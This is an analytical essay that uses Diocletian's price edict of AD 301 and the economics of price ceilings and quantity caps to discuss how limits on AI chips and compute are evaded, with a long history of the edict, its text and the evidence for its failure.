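# Diocletian's price edict and the design of caps on AI compute and use

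## Price ceilings, quantity caps and the reward for evading them

In AD 301 the Roman emperor Diocletian and his three co-rulers issued the Edict on Maximum Prices, which capped the prices of more than a thousand goods and services. According to the traditional account, traders evaded it, goods disappeared from the markets, and the authorities soon abandoned it. Governments today place a different kind of limit on artificial intelligence. The United States, for example, restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips. The heads of AI companies have also begun to propose limits on how capable their systems may become.

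These rules forbid exchanges that both buyer and seller want. A merchant who sold above the edict's price had a willing customer, and so does a dealer who gets a restricted chip to a buyer in a prohibited country. Whether people obey such a law depends partly on how much they would gain by breaking it, which we can work out with basic economics.

### One market under two limits

A price ceiling is a legal maximum price for a good or service. A quantity cap is a legal limit on how much of something people may make, hold or use. The edict was a long list of price ceilings, while most limits on AI are quantity caps or something close to them.

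Suppose buyers in a market want 100 − P units at price P, and suppliers offer P units. With no limit, the two quantities match when 100 − P = P, so the price settles at 50 and 50 units are sold.

Now suppose the government sets a ceiling of 30. Suppliers offer 30 units and buyers want 70, so 40 units of demand go unmet. If the 30 units go to the people who value them most, the demand equation implies that the buyer of the thirtieth would pay up to 100 − 30 = 70 for it. The supply equation implies that its supplier needs only 30. The gap, meaning the difference between what the last permitted unit is worth to a buyer and what it costs to supply, is therefore 40. A supplier and a disappointed buyer who illegally trade one more unit have nearly that much to divide between them.

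If a cap replaces the ceiling, suppliers may sell 30 units in all, at any price they can get. Buyers bid against each other until the price reaches 70. The last unit still costs 30 to supply, so the gap is again 40, and anyone who can supply an extra unit without a permit faces the same temptation as before. But a permit holder can now sell at 70 and keep the 40 openly. This extra income, which goes to whoever holds the permitted units when a cap makes them scarce, is called scarcity rent. In this example it comes to 30 × 40 = 1,200.

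| | No limit | Price ceiling of 30 | Quantity cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful price | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Units sold | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Units wanted at that price | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Gap on the last unit | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Who may lawfully collect the gap | – | nobody | permit holders |

For any cap of q units below 50, the gap is (100 − q) − q, or 100 − 2q. A cap of 45 leaves a gap of 10, while a cap of 10 leaves a gap of 80, because tightening the cap raises what buyers would pay and lowers the cost of the last unit. Growth in demand also widens the gap, even if the cap stays the same. If demand grows to 200 − P units, the gap under a cap of 30 rises from 40 to 140.

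New York's taxi licences show how valuable a permit can become when the number is capped. In the 1930s the city issued 11,787 medallions, the licences a cab needs to pick up passengers on the street, at $10 each. Macmillan's *Controlling Quantities*, a textbook chapter on quotas, puts the number at only about 15,000 eight decades later. By 2013 a medallion sold for $1 million to $1.2 million.

### Where the gap goes

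A price ceiling bars sellers from collecting the difference between the legal price and the free-market price, but buyers can still bear it through waiting or side payments. The economist Hugh Rockoff illustrates this in an Econlib article with the American petrol ceiling of 1979, which was about $1.00 a gallon. If the free-market price would have been $1.20, a driver who buys ten gallons saves $2 in cash. But if she first waits half an hour in line, and her time is worth $8 an hour, she has spent $10 in cash and $4 worth of time, or $1.40 a gallon. She is worse off than she would have been without the ceiling, and the filling station has gained nothing from her wait. Dealers also kept some petrol back for friends, old customers and people who paid a little on the side.

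Queues and favours also send goods to the wrong people. In the example, the 70 units that buyers want at a price of 30 are worth anything from 30 to 100 to them. If the 30 available units go out by pure luck, the average one is worth 65 to its buyer, who gains 35, and buyers as a group gain 1,050. In the free market they gained 1,250. The ceiling has left buyers poorer on the whole, before anyone counts the hours in line. (Had every unit gone to the keenest buyers, they would have gained 1,650, so the result depends heavily on who gets served.)

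Under a quantity cap, the rent goes to whoever owns the permit. The Macmillan chapter describes a simplified taxi market in which the city allows 8 million rides a year, passengers pay $6 a ride and drivers would work for $4. An owner who doesn't drive can rent out his permit, or medallion, for exactly $2 a ride, because other drivers would outbid anyone who offered less and would lose money by paying more. An owner who drives his own cab earns the same $2 on top of the $4 he would work for, in place of the rental income.

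People who own valuable permits will defend their value. When New York decided to add 900 taxis in 2004, medallion owners feared that their medallions would lose value, and the city raised fares by 25 per cent to placate them. This helps a regulator, because permit holders have a reason to report competitors who operate without permits, but it also makes the cap hard to loosen once it is no longer needed.

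If regulators cap a total without assigning shares, people can waste the extra profit the cap creates by racing to claim as much as possible. Alaska once limited its crab catch this way. Crews rushed out in icy water to fill their holds before the fleet reached the limit, which took three days in 2004. During the years of the race, an average of 7.3 crab fishers died annually. In 2006, regulators gave each boat its own quota, which the owner could sell or lease. By 2010, the season's catch took 20 days.

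### How people get round a limit

Someone tempted to evade a limit weighs the gap against the cost of concealment and the risk of a penalty. If the gap is 40 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine must exceed 400 per unit before evasion loses money on average, leaving aside the cost of concealment. If the gap doubles, either the fine or the chance of getting caught must double too. Price ceilings and quantity caps encourage the various forms of evasion to different degrees.

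The simplest form of evasion is illegal sale. Rockoff notes that black-market prices can rise above the free-market price as well as the legal one, because the remaining buyers are desperate and sellers want payment for the risk. In the example, an illegal unit could fetch nearly 70, against a free-market price of 50. People who obey the law also lose out to people who break it. Another Macmillan chapter, on price ceilings, emphasizes this problem in its account of rent control.

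Sellers can also withhold goods. At a ceiling of 30, anyone whose costs are higher loses money on each sale and stops selling, while others hold back stock for favoured customers or drop their cheaper lines. American clothing makers dropped cheaper lines during the Second World War, and the government repeatedly tried and failed to make them continue. Quantity caps give sellers little reason to withhold goods, since they can charge whatever buyers will pay.

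Sellers can get around a price ceiling by lowering quality, which is a less visible way of raising the price. Wartime butchers added fat to hamburger, confectioners shrank their candy bars, and landlords under rent control cut back on repairs. Officials can set product standards, such as a minimum amount of lean meat or a coat of paint every year, but then they need inspectors to check them. Under a quantity cap, people instead try to get as much as possible out of each unit that the authorities count. New York limited the number of taxis but not the number of rides, so drivers fitted in as many rides as they could. A cap on the number of AI chips would likewise push buyers towards the most powerful chips they could get.

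In relabelling, a seller passes off a forbidden exchange as a permitted one. During the First World War, shoppers who wanted wheat flour at the official price often had to buy unwanted rye or potato flour too, so part of the true price of wheat was billed as the price of other flour. With chips, the false label may be a destination. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, which supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, over "potential false declarations". At issue is whether servers it declared for Malaysia went on to another country. American authorities are also conducting a criminal investigation.

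The last form, moving elsewhere, is often legal. A New York car service that takes bookings in advance needs no medallion, and such services came to carry many passengers who would otherwise have taken taxis. When the US government controlled only selected prices in the Second World War, demand and supplies shifted to goods without ceilings, and the government ended up controlling prices across the economy. Similarly, American law bans the sale of the country's most advanced AI chips to China, but Tang describes how Chinese companies could rent the use of such chips in third countries, an arrangement that rules on physical exports did not cover.

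### Compute and how to count it

Compute means both the processing work of training or running AI models and the chips that do it. In training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, over a vast quantity of examples until the model performs well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into pretraining, which yields a raw model of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that the same chips can be used for both training and inference because most of the arithmetic in each splits into pieces that a chip can process in parallel. A cap on chips therefore limits both, while a cap on training leaves the owner free to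 use the chips for inference.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, though real training runs fall well short of full speed.

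Since many chip designs are in use, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. The research group Epoch AI converts using each chip's highest 8-bit speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, since chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and therefore in how useful they are for a given job. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured this way, tripled in 2025. American export rules use a related score, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000.

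### Limits on AI in late 2026

The rule closest to a textbook quantity cap is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports. It allows case-by-case licences for selling China chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, provided that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of shipments to customers in the United States. It therefore limits both the number of chips and the power of each. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, exporters also need a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered firms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold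 as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 H100s. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties rather than a ban on developers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Limits on capability are still proposals. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each step up. The November rule also removes one control on releasing or transferring models, an export classification for AI model weights (a model's trained parameters) that dated from January 2025.

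### Where the comparison with Rome is loose

Diocletian and his colleagues wanted goods to stay plentiful and cheap, whereas people who propose a cap on AI want to make something scarce. If everybody obeys a price ceiling of 30, the market in the example has 20 fewer units than before and 40 units of unmet demand, so the ceiling defeats its own purpose even without evasion. If everybody obeys a quantity cap of 30, the market has exactly the quantity the regulator chose. Empty Roman markets, if the tradition about them is right, are therefore evidence against price ceilings but of little use to a regulator of AI. Roman evasion is more instructive, because the gap rewards evasion in the same way under a ceiling and a cap.

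The gap is also harder for an AI regulator to eliminate. Roman officials could have narrowed it by raising the ceiling, which would have brought more goods to market, as they wanted. A regulator who caps compute can narrow it only by allowing more compute or reducing demand. Auctioning the permits would send the scarcity rent to the treasury, but an unlicensed supplier could still charge 70 for a unit that costs little more than 30.

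Complaints also help less in enforcing a compute cap than a price ceiling. A Roman shopper who had to pay more than the listed price had a grievance and could name the seller. The buyer of a smuggled chip has no such grievance, and the people the cap is meant to protect take no part in the sale. When a developer trains a forbidden model on its own hardware, there is no sale, and the reward for evasion is the extra compute's value to the developer minus its cost.

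A regulator of compute, however, has far fewer people to watch. The edict applied to sellers of everyday goods across an empire, while Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. John Kenneth Galbraith, who helped run American price control in the Second World War, argued that the prices of big industrial firms were relatively easy to control, partly because the firms had plenty of administrators whom the government could press into service. Rockoff thinks Galbraith overstated the firms' market power, and adds that controlling them alone did not work because demand and supplies moved to the rest of the economy. The concentration of compute helps a regulator only while the buyers shut out by a cap cannot get compute elsewhere.

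## What the edict of AD 301 ordered

Diocletian issued the edict in the summer or late autumn of 301 (historians disagree about the date), jointly with Maximian, his fellow senior emperor in the west, and two junior emperors, Galerius and Constantius. It capped the prices of shippers who carried grain out of Alexandria, and bath attendants could charge at most 2 denarii a bather for guarding clothes. Diocletian could not enforce these limits through a few large firms.

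No complete copy of the edict survives. Scholars have assembled the text from broken inscriptions, with the largest share coming from Aphrodisias, a city in what is now south-western Turkey. Michael Crawford, who has worked on the edict since the 1970s, published the fullest version in 2023 as *Diocletian's Edict of Maximum Prices at the Civil Basilica in Aphrodisias*. Dickey (2024), Bernier (2025) and Kantor (2026) have each published a review under the same title. Crawford divides the list into 70 chapters, up from 37 in the previous standard edition, and Bernier puts the number of entries at over 1,400. An older English version, Kropff's *An English translation of the Edict on Maximum Prices* (2016), is free online and covers nearly everything, though Kantor notes some gaps, especially in the last chapter.

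### Greed, soldiers and a limit on prices

In a long preamble, the emperors thanked the gods for their victories over foreign enemies and condemned the greed of merchants at home. They complained that traders profited from bad harvests and resented good rain, because plenty would bring prices down. They said they had kept quiet for years in the hope that the traders would reform themselves.

Their most concrete complaint was that sellers raised prices wherever soldiers marched, "not fourfold or eightfold" but beyond anything language could express, until a single purchase left a soldier "deprived of his bonus and his salary". By their account, the taxes that the whole empire paid to support the army ended up with profiteers.

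The emperors blamed high prices only on greed. They did not mention the coinage, which the Roman government had debased for decades, as Archaeology's *The Cost of Doing Business* (2026) points out. They also did not consider that merchants' costs might have risen. A ceiling does no harm if the whole increase is extortion, but it drives out sellers whose costs have gone up.

The emperors also insisted that they were setting a limit on prices, not the prices themselves. They explained that many provinces enjoyed low prices and that it would be wrong to interfere with these. Sellers could charge anything up to the limit, so it would matter only where goods became expensive.

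Even so, the edict was a departure for Roman law, and Dickey quotes Crawford's verdict that it was "a radical reversal of earlier Roman practice". Jurists had held that a buyer and a seller could each try to get the better of the other over price. Greek cities sometimes fixed the prices of fish and other goods, but Rome had mostly kept to narrow measures. One statute punished people who conspired to raise the price of grain. Another rule capped the price of cinnabar, a red pigment from a state-owned mine in southern Spain, at 70 sesterces a pound. According to Pliny the Elder, the contractors who ran the mine got round the cap by adulterating the pigment.

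### One ceiling everywhere, on pain of death

The same ceilings applied throughout the empire, and a merchant who carried goods from one province to another could not exceed them to cover the cost of the journey. The emperors wrote that people who transported goods "will not sell more dearly anywhere".

The edict set the maximum price of a modius of wheat at 100 denarii in both Alexandria and Rome, and the maximum charge for shipping it from Alexandria to Rome at 16. A merchant who paid the full freight rate could therefore profit only if he bought the wheat in Egypt for less than 84 denarii. The usual dry measure in the list is the kastrensis modius, whose size is uncertain. Kropff gives 17.5 litres, while Scheidel (2013), in *Explaining the maritime freight charges in Diocletian's Price Edict*, gives 12.9.

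Road transport cost much more. A wagon carrying 1,200 Roman pounds (about 390 kilograms) could cost up to 20 denarii a mile. Wheat weighs roughly three-quarters of a kilogram per litre, so hauling one modius 100 miles at the full rate cost between 49 and 67 denarii, depending on which estimate of the modius is right. If the harvest failed in an inland city, a merchant paying that rate could lawfully sell grain from 100 miles away without a loss only if he had bought it for about half the ceiling price or less. Normally, high prices in a city short of grain cover the cost of bringing it from places that have plenty. The emperors capped those prices, so the merchant had to bear the transport cost.

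The edict set the death penalty for anyone who charged more than the ceiling, any buyer who colluded with a seller to pay more, and anyone who withheld necessary goods or services. The emperors called withholding the worse offence, arguing that creating a scarcity does more harm than exploiting one. They had evidently foreseen that merchants would rather keep their stock than sell it at a loss. But the rule against withholding applied only to people who already had something to sell. It did not require farmers to plant as much as before or merchants to stay in business.

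The penalty for buyers also gave anyone who paid too much good reason not to report the seller, because he had committed a capital crime himself. Only a shopper who refused to pay could do so safely.

The emperors openly relied on fear, writing that people rarely behave well of their own accord and that dread is the best teacher of duty. They added that nobody should think the penalty harsh, since anyone could avoid it by keeping to the limits. The same penalty applied to overcharging for any listed item, from an egg to a lion. The emperors did not appoint inspectors, set a trial procedure or offer a reward to informers, so it is hard to tell from the text how they expected officials to enforce the edict.

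### From eggs to lions

The edict's list starts with food and wages, then covers leather, timber, metals, glass, clothing, gold, slaves, animals, drugs, dyes and, finally, transport by water. Every price is in denarii, which by then were only a unit of account; people paid in other coins. The ceilings in the table below come from Kropff. The last column converts each into days of work at the maximum wage for a farm labourer, 25 denarii a day plus his keep.

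| Item | Ceiling in denarii | Days of farm wages |
|---|---|---|
| Four eggs | 4 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary wine, about half a litre | 8 | 0.3 |
| Pork, one Roman pound (327 g) | 12 | 0.5 |
| Falernian wine, about half a litre | 30 | 1.2 |
| Wheat, one kastrensis modius | 100 | 4 |
| Farm worker's boots, best quality, without hobnails | 120 | 4.8 |
| Lawyer's fee for pleading a case | 1,000 | 40 |
| Male slave aged 16 to 40 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
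| Male lion, first class | 150,000 | 6,000 |

A labourer had to work four days to buy a modius of wheat if his wage and the price of wheat were both at their ceilings. A day's pay would then have bought 4.4 litres on the larger estimate of the modius and 3.2 on the smaller. Many women would have had to work longer, since the ceiling for a woman weaving tunics was 12 or 16 denarii a day, depending on the cloth. The working paper *How prosperous were the Romans?* compares the edict's wages with its prices and finds that a labourer earned just enough for a minimal subsistence basket of goods, much like labourers in the poorer parts of Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. But these wages and prices are legal maxima, so they show what labourers actually lived on only if actual wages and prices stood in about the same proportion.

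The compilers set separate ceilings for different grades to stop sellers from cutting quality instead of raising prices. Year-old wine had a ceiling of 24 denarii for the first quality and 16 for the second. A scribe could charge up to 25 denarii for a hundred lines of his best writing and 20 for the next best. For fruit and vegetables, the compilers often kept the price the same and changed the number, so 4 denarii bought five lettuces of the best quality or ten of the second.

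The edict set its most detailed ceilings for linen. A woman's wide-sleeved tunic had 21 ceilings, ranging from 600 to 11,000 denarii. Fifteen covered three grades of cloth from each of five sources, mostly towns in the eastern Mediterranean such as Tarsus and Byblus. Three covered lower-quality tunics from ordinary workshops, and the last three covered coarse linen for common people and slaves.

With so many grades, sellers could profit from false labels. A third-grade tunic from Tarsus had a ceiling of 6,000 denarii and a first-grade one 10,000. A seller who passed off a third-grade tunic as first-grade could gain 4,000 denarii, or 160 days of a farm labourer's pay, while appearing to obey the law. An official had to know linen well enough to tell the grades apart to catch him. Place names may also have been ambiguous. The historian Benet Salway, speaking to Archaeology, wonders whether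 a "British" cloak had to come from Britain or only had to look like one that did, as cheddar has become a general name for a type of cheese.

For some goods the compilers did not set a single price. They let the buyer and seller of a skilled slave agree a price, provided it was no more than double that of an unskilled slave of the same age and sex. Some kinds of bed cover had to be priced by the weight of the wool, the dyeing and the embroidery. Buyers and sellers were to value unlisted garments with purple by their materials and workmanship. The compilers also left out land, ships, gemstones and every kind of stone except marble.

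### How officials drew up the list

The edict's price list must have taken months to compile. A damaged papyrus dated 12 April 300 appears to be a declaration of a commodity's price, which an official may have collected to prepare for the edict. If so, the compilers started from reports of real prices well over a year before they finished.

The edict's compilers cannot have collected a price report for every entry. The ceilings for first-grade women's tunics fall from 11,000 to 10,000, 9,000, 8,000 and 7,000 denarii down the list of five linen sources, and real markets seldom produce such even steps. The compilers seem to have settled on plausible prices for the best and worst cloth and calculated many of the prices in between.

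The compilers may also have rounded prices to suit the coins. Bernier argues that the prices fit coins worth 2, 4 and 25 denarii, and that the compilers therefore knew of that year's currency decree, which raised the value of one common coin from 2 denarii to 4. Crawford thinks they did not know of the decree.

Historians can check the sea freight charges better than any other part of the list. The places of departure are mostly in alphabetical order by their Greek names, although the edict is in Latin. The provinces are those that existed before Diocletian reorganized them, so the compilers must have used an outdated list. Pascal Arnaud suggested in 2007 that the compilers had allowed one denarius per modius for each day at sea. Earlier historians had found little connection between the charges and the distances.

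Scheidel tested the idea with ORBIS, a computer model of travel in the Roman world that simulates the winds month by month. Across 48 of the routes, one denarius paid for an average of 1.06 days of sailing, and differences in sailing time accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the charges. The charges for fourteen routes were out by more than a third, but he found an explanation for most of these, such as a captain who kept to the coast instead of crossing open water. The clearest mistake was a charge of 8 denarii from the province of Asia to Africa, a voyage of about 14 days in the model.

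Scheidel suspects that officials worked out the rate from a few major routes and then applied it to the rest, a sensible shortcut that gave a roughly consistent table. He notes that his result does not settle whether one denarius a day was enough to keep a ship at sea.

The compilers also converted cargo other than grain into modii, the measure used for grain. They counted a human passenger as 25 modii, a horse as 60 and a sheep as 10. A passenger's fare from Alexandria to Rome could therefore be up to 400 denarii, or 16 days of farm wages.

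### The second freight table

A new version of the chapter on water transport reached Aphrodisias after the carvers had finished the list and closed it with the words "With good luck, for many years". Salway (2021) concludes in *The Maritime Chapter of Diocletian's Prices Edict* that the emperors meant it to replace the old chapter, not to supplement it. The new chapter was more than twice as long. Officials had moved the routes from Rome to the top and added detail on the western Mediterranean, which suggests that someone in the west had read a draft and thought it inadequate.

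They had also corrected the charges for river boats. In the first version a boatman could charge one denarius per modius for every 20 miles in either direction. Scheidel cites this disregard of river currents as an example of how schematic the edict was. In the second version the rate stayed at one denarius downstream but rose to two upstream. The carvers added the new chapter without removing the old one, so the wall at Aphrodisias showed two different limits for the same journey upriver.

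The most important change exempted state cargoes from the new charges on many routes, including those from Rome. These cargoes kept their own schedule of rates, as did state grain on river boats. That schedule has not survived, and Salway leaves open whether its rates were lower or higher than the public ones. Lower rates would mean that the government had reserved cheap transport for itself. Higher rates seem the more natural reading, since the state could have paid less than the maximum without an exemption. In that case, officials had probably realised that shipowners would not carry the state's grain at the official price, and had exempted the state from the ceiling while keeping it in force for private merchants.

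### Publication in the provinces

The emperors sent the edict to the provincial governors, some of whom had it carved in stone. Archaeologists know of about 42 copies, more than of any other inscribed text from the Roman world. All of them seem to come originally from a few eastern provinces: Achaea (southern Greece), Crete, Cyrenaica, Egypt, and the joint province of Phrygia and Caria in western Anatolia. No other province in Anatolia has produced a copy. *Fulvius Asticus on the Tetrarchic Price Edict* (Blanco Pérez, 2025) argues that this pattern suggests a few keen governors chose to have the edict carved. The pattern doesn't show how people elsewhere heard of the law. Kropff finds the absence of western copies puzzling, because the emperors claimed to legislate for the whole realm and set freight charges for western harbours.

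At Aphrodisias, masons carved the whole text, about 4,000 lines and 62,000 characters, across the front of the civil basilica, a public building for business and government. According to Archaeology, only Aphrodisias and Aezani, a city about 180 kilometres to the north-east, are known to have finished the carving. At Stratonicea, also in Caria, the masons stopped about a third of the way through, in the middle of the chapter on timber.

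Few passers-by could have read the inscribed edict. Most copies are in Latin but stood among Greek speakers. In Achaea officials had the price list translated, but every known copy of the preamble, which contains the rules and penalties, is in Latin. At Aphrodisias the opening chapters, on food and wages, began about four metres above the ground, where a person who knew Latin could make them out. The masons squeezed the chapters on clothing into the space near the tops of the columns, in letters less than half an inch high.

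Salway told Archaeology that a shopper could still have dragged a seller to the wall and pointed to the maximum price, and a Greek translation on papyrus may have been available inside the building. Philip Stinson, the archaeologist who reconstructed the façade, thinks the display mainly served to show that the emperor was "on the job".

At Aezani, masons carved the price list on the macellum, the city's food market, followed by an explanation in the people's own language, Greek. This was a short edict by Fulvius Asticus, the governor of Phrygia and Caria. He told the public that the emperors, in their divine foresight, wanted everyone to have a plentiful living and nobody to go without necessities because of other people's greed. He added that they had arranged for the measure to last for ever, and that a copy of the law stood above his own words.

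Asticus simplified the law considerably. The emperors had specified that they were setting a limit, not prices, but he announced "a fair and fixed price" for everything and mentioned no penalty. The macellum probably never carried the preamble, so his edict may have been the only account of the law on the building. A shopper who relied on it would have thought that the emperors had fixed prices, and would not have known that a seller could charge less or that buyer and seller could both be put to death for a sale above the limit.

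## How the edict failed and how good the evidence is

Diocletian's price limits had probably lapsed by the time he abdicated in 305, although Fulvius Asticus, the governor of Phrygia and Caria, had told the people there that the limits would last for ever. No official explanation survives, and most of what modern writers say about the failure is based on two sentences by Lactantius, who hated Diocletian.

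### Lactantius

Lactantius wrote in *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died* that Diocletian first made everything expensive by his own extortions and then tried to limit prices by law. By his account, "much blood was shed for the veriest trifles", people were afraid to put anything on sale, and the scarcity became worse than ever. He wrote that the law destroyed a great many people before necessity forced its repeal.

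Lactantius was in a good position to know, because he taught rhetoric in Nicomedia, the city in north-western Anatolia that Diocletian was trying to turn into a rival to Rome. But he was also a Christian, writing more than ten years after the edict, when Diocletian's persecution of the church was over, and he said at the outset that he wanted to show how God had punished the persecutors. In the chapter that mentions the edict, he claims that people living off taxes had come to outnumber those who paid them, and that farmland had turned back into woodland. He adds that anyone with a well-kept field or an elegant house could expect a false charge and a death sentence. Given his purpose, he is unlikely to have reported it if the edict had worked fairly well for a year or two.

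Lactantius was also selective about whom he blamed. Four emperors issued the edict, but he attributes it to Diocletian alone. He says Constantius, one of the other three, deserved to rule the whole empire by himself. Constantius was the father of Constantine, who was in power when Lactantius wrote.

Lactantius says that merchants withheld their goods, and this is still the easiest to believe of everything he reports about the edict. The emperors, whom he despised, must have expected merchants to do this, because they had made it a crime.

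The bloodshed is harder to assess. Lactantius names no victim, city or date, and he doesn't say who killed whom. He may mean that officials executed traders over small sums, or that shoppers fought over the goods still on sale. Executions would better explain why sellers were afraid, although riots would frighten them too.

Lactantius says sellers hid their goods out of fear, whereas an economist would say they stopped selling because the capped price no longer covered their costs. In the model market with a ceiling of 30, sellers stop for that reason even if nobody enforces the law with violence. Either cause would produce a shortage, and Lactantius's two sentences are too short to show how much each contributed.

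### The missing black market

Lactantius describes no black market, though one word he uses could imply one. The English translation has "scarcity", but he wrote *caritas*, which usually means high prices, and the emperors used it that way in their preamble. If he meant that prices rose even further, somebody must have been selling above the ceilings.

Modern writers are more definite. Peter Edwell, a historian of the ancient world, writes in johansen.se's *Skyrocketing prices are an age-old problem* that official caps "inevitably created a black market". He cites no Roman who bought or sold illegally, and the word "inevitably" suggests he is reasoning from how price caps generally work. A Macmillan history textbook also argues from general tendencies, saying the edict had little chance of success because fixed prices tend to make people produce less and hoard what they have.

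Both are probably right, since a large gap would have tempted Roman traders as it would anyone else. But people who then cite the edict as historical proof that price ceilings create black markets are counting the economic theory twice, once as theory and once as Roman history.

The Roman evidence is hard to apply to quantity caps. There is fairly good evidence that sellers withheld goods, but that has little bearing on caps. Illegal sales matter much more, and the evidence for them is mostly inference.

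### Prices after 301

The best check on Lactantius would be a series of prices people actually paid in the years after the edict. *Third-Century Price Inflation Reassessed* (Kelly, 2021) reports that only Egypt has produced enough price records to measure inflation. Kelly went through 18,962 papyri but found little from Alexandria, the largest city. Nearly all the usable prices for grain and wine come from Middle Egypt.

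Kelly's study stops at AD 270, but it helps to correct a common exaggeration about the crisis that Diocletian faced. Ancient History Sourcebook quotes a claim that the price of a measure of Egyptian wheat rose from seven or eight drachmas in the second century to 120,000, an inflation of "15,000 percent during the third century". The percentage is wrong, because a rise from 8 to 120,000 is 15,000-fold, or about 1.5 million per cent. The date must be wrong as well. The usual Egyptian measure, the artaba, held about 39 litres, and the edict capped the price of that much wheat at about 1,200 drachmas (a drachma was a quarter of a denarius). If wheat had already reached 120,000 drachmas, the cap would have been about a hundredth of the market price.

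Kelly finds a much less dramatic pattern. The price of wheat in Egypt roughly doubled between 160 and 190 and then held fairly steady, while other goods kept getting more expensive. Around 274, a generation before the edict, prices jumped at least tenfold.

The historian Simon Corcoran examined the edict's aftermath in *The Empire of the Tetrarchs* (1996), a study of the laws and letters of Diocletian and his colleagues. Some prices recorded as late as 311 still seem to fall within the edict's limits. This is weak evidence that sellers obeyed the edict, because market prices may have been below the limits anyway.

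Egypt is also a poor place to look for harm from the edict. It shipped grain to Rome, so wheat was presumably cheaper there than in the cities it supplied, and a ceiling of 100 denarii that caused shortages in Rome might have had no effect in an Egyptian village. The ceilings would have done the most harm in inland cities after a bad harvest and along the roads that armies used, and historians have far fewer prices from such places.

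Officials seem to have still used the edict's prices for some state purchases, such as soldiers' clothing, as late as 323. Fikhman (1991), in *State and Prices in Byzantine Egypt*, explains that the state made farmers and craftsmen deliver goods at prices it fixed, usually below the market. Officials therefore had good reason to keep a list of low prices long after private traders had begun to ignore it.

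Gold prices give a clearer picture. *The Constantian Monetary Revolution* (Roger Bagnall and Gilles Bransbourg, *ISAW Papers* 14, 2019) records them. The table converts its figures into denarii, at 1,500 denarii to the talent.

| Year | Price | Denarii per pound of gold | Multiple of the edict's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Official transaction | 60,000 | 0.8 |
| 301 | Ceiling in the edict | 72,000 | 1 |
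| Probably 318 | Private transaction | 432,000 | 6 |
| 324 | Official purchase | 252,000 | 3.5 |
| 324 | Official purchase | 313,500 | 4.4 |

By about 318 a private buyer was paying six times the edict's ceiling for gold. In 324 the government paid less than that buyer had, although its coins had got much worse in the meantime, but it still paid several times the ceiling. The ceiling on gold therefore no longer held by then, but these prices come too late to show when it failed.

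Lactantius is the only source that reports a formal repeal. Diocletian may have cancelled the law, as Lactantius says, or officials may have stopped applying it without a repeal. A repeal would mean that the emperors themselves recognized the failure within four years.

### The coins and the calendar

Changes in the currency are the best-documented possible cause. A decree that took effect on 1 September 301 doubled the official value of the nummus, a copper coin with a little silver in it, from 12.5 denarii to 25. This affected nearly every purchase. Kropff explains that the nummus was the main coin in circulation because people treated gold coins as bullion and seldom saw silver ones.

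Suppose a merchant had been charging 100 denarii, or eight nummi, for a cloak. After 1 September the same price brought him only four nummi, and he had to charge 200 denarii to get eight. A ceiling of 120 denarii would have left him room to raise his price in August, but in September it would have limited him to fewer than five coins. Under that ceiling, the decree reduced his takings by 40 per cent, unless he and his suppliers were willing to treat each coin as worth twice as much as before.

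Bagnall and Bransbourg think that fourth-century prices rose in steps, moving up to match each time the government put less metal into the coins or raised their official value. By about 320 the nummus had lost some three-quarters of its original metal, while its official value was still 25 denarii, twice what it had been. Together, these changes should have multiplied prices by eight. Two market sales of gold between 310 and 318 show a roughly sevenfold rise since 300. Two sales are not many, and Bagnall and Bransbourg warn that the prices of other goods are hard to compare, but the match is close.

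Much of that loss of metal came too late to explain why the edict had lapsed by 305. The doubling of September 301 came early enough to have contributed, but how much it did depends on whether the emperors issued the edict before or after it.

Historians have usually dated the edict to between 20 November and 9 December 301, after the emperors doubled the value of the coins. A copy from Egypt dates it to Diocletian's eighteenth year as emperor and his eighteenth year of tribunician power, a formal authority that emperors renewed annually. The first of these years began on 20 November, on the usual reckoning, and the second ended on 9 December. On this dating, prices jumped after the doubling, and the emperors then tried to hold them down by law.

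Bagnall and Bransbourg broadly accept this sequence. They argue that the edict was meant to protect the buying power of a coin whose metal was now worth less than half its face value. Soldiers, officials and the treasury all held many of these coins, and the treasury used them to buy gold and silver from people who were forced to sell.

Crawford dates the price edict to the summer of 301, before the currency documents. Bernier's review of *Diocletian's Edict of Maximum Prices at the Civil Basilica in Aphrodisias* gives Crawford's two main reasons. First, the masons at Aphrodisias carved the currency documents at the top of a pier beside the façade, an odd place for them unless the price list already filled the rest of the space. Second, officials could not have compiled such a long and orderly list within a few weeks of a sudden rise in prices. Crawford adds that the preamble treats high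 prices as an old grievance, and he thinks Diocletian would have looked foolish claiming years of patience if the trouble had started two months earlier.

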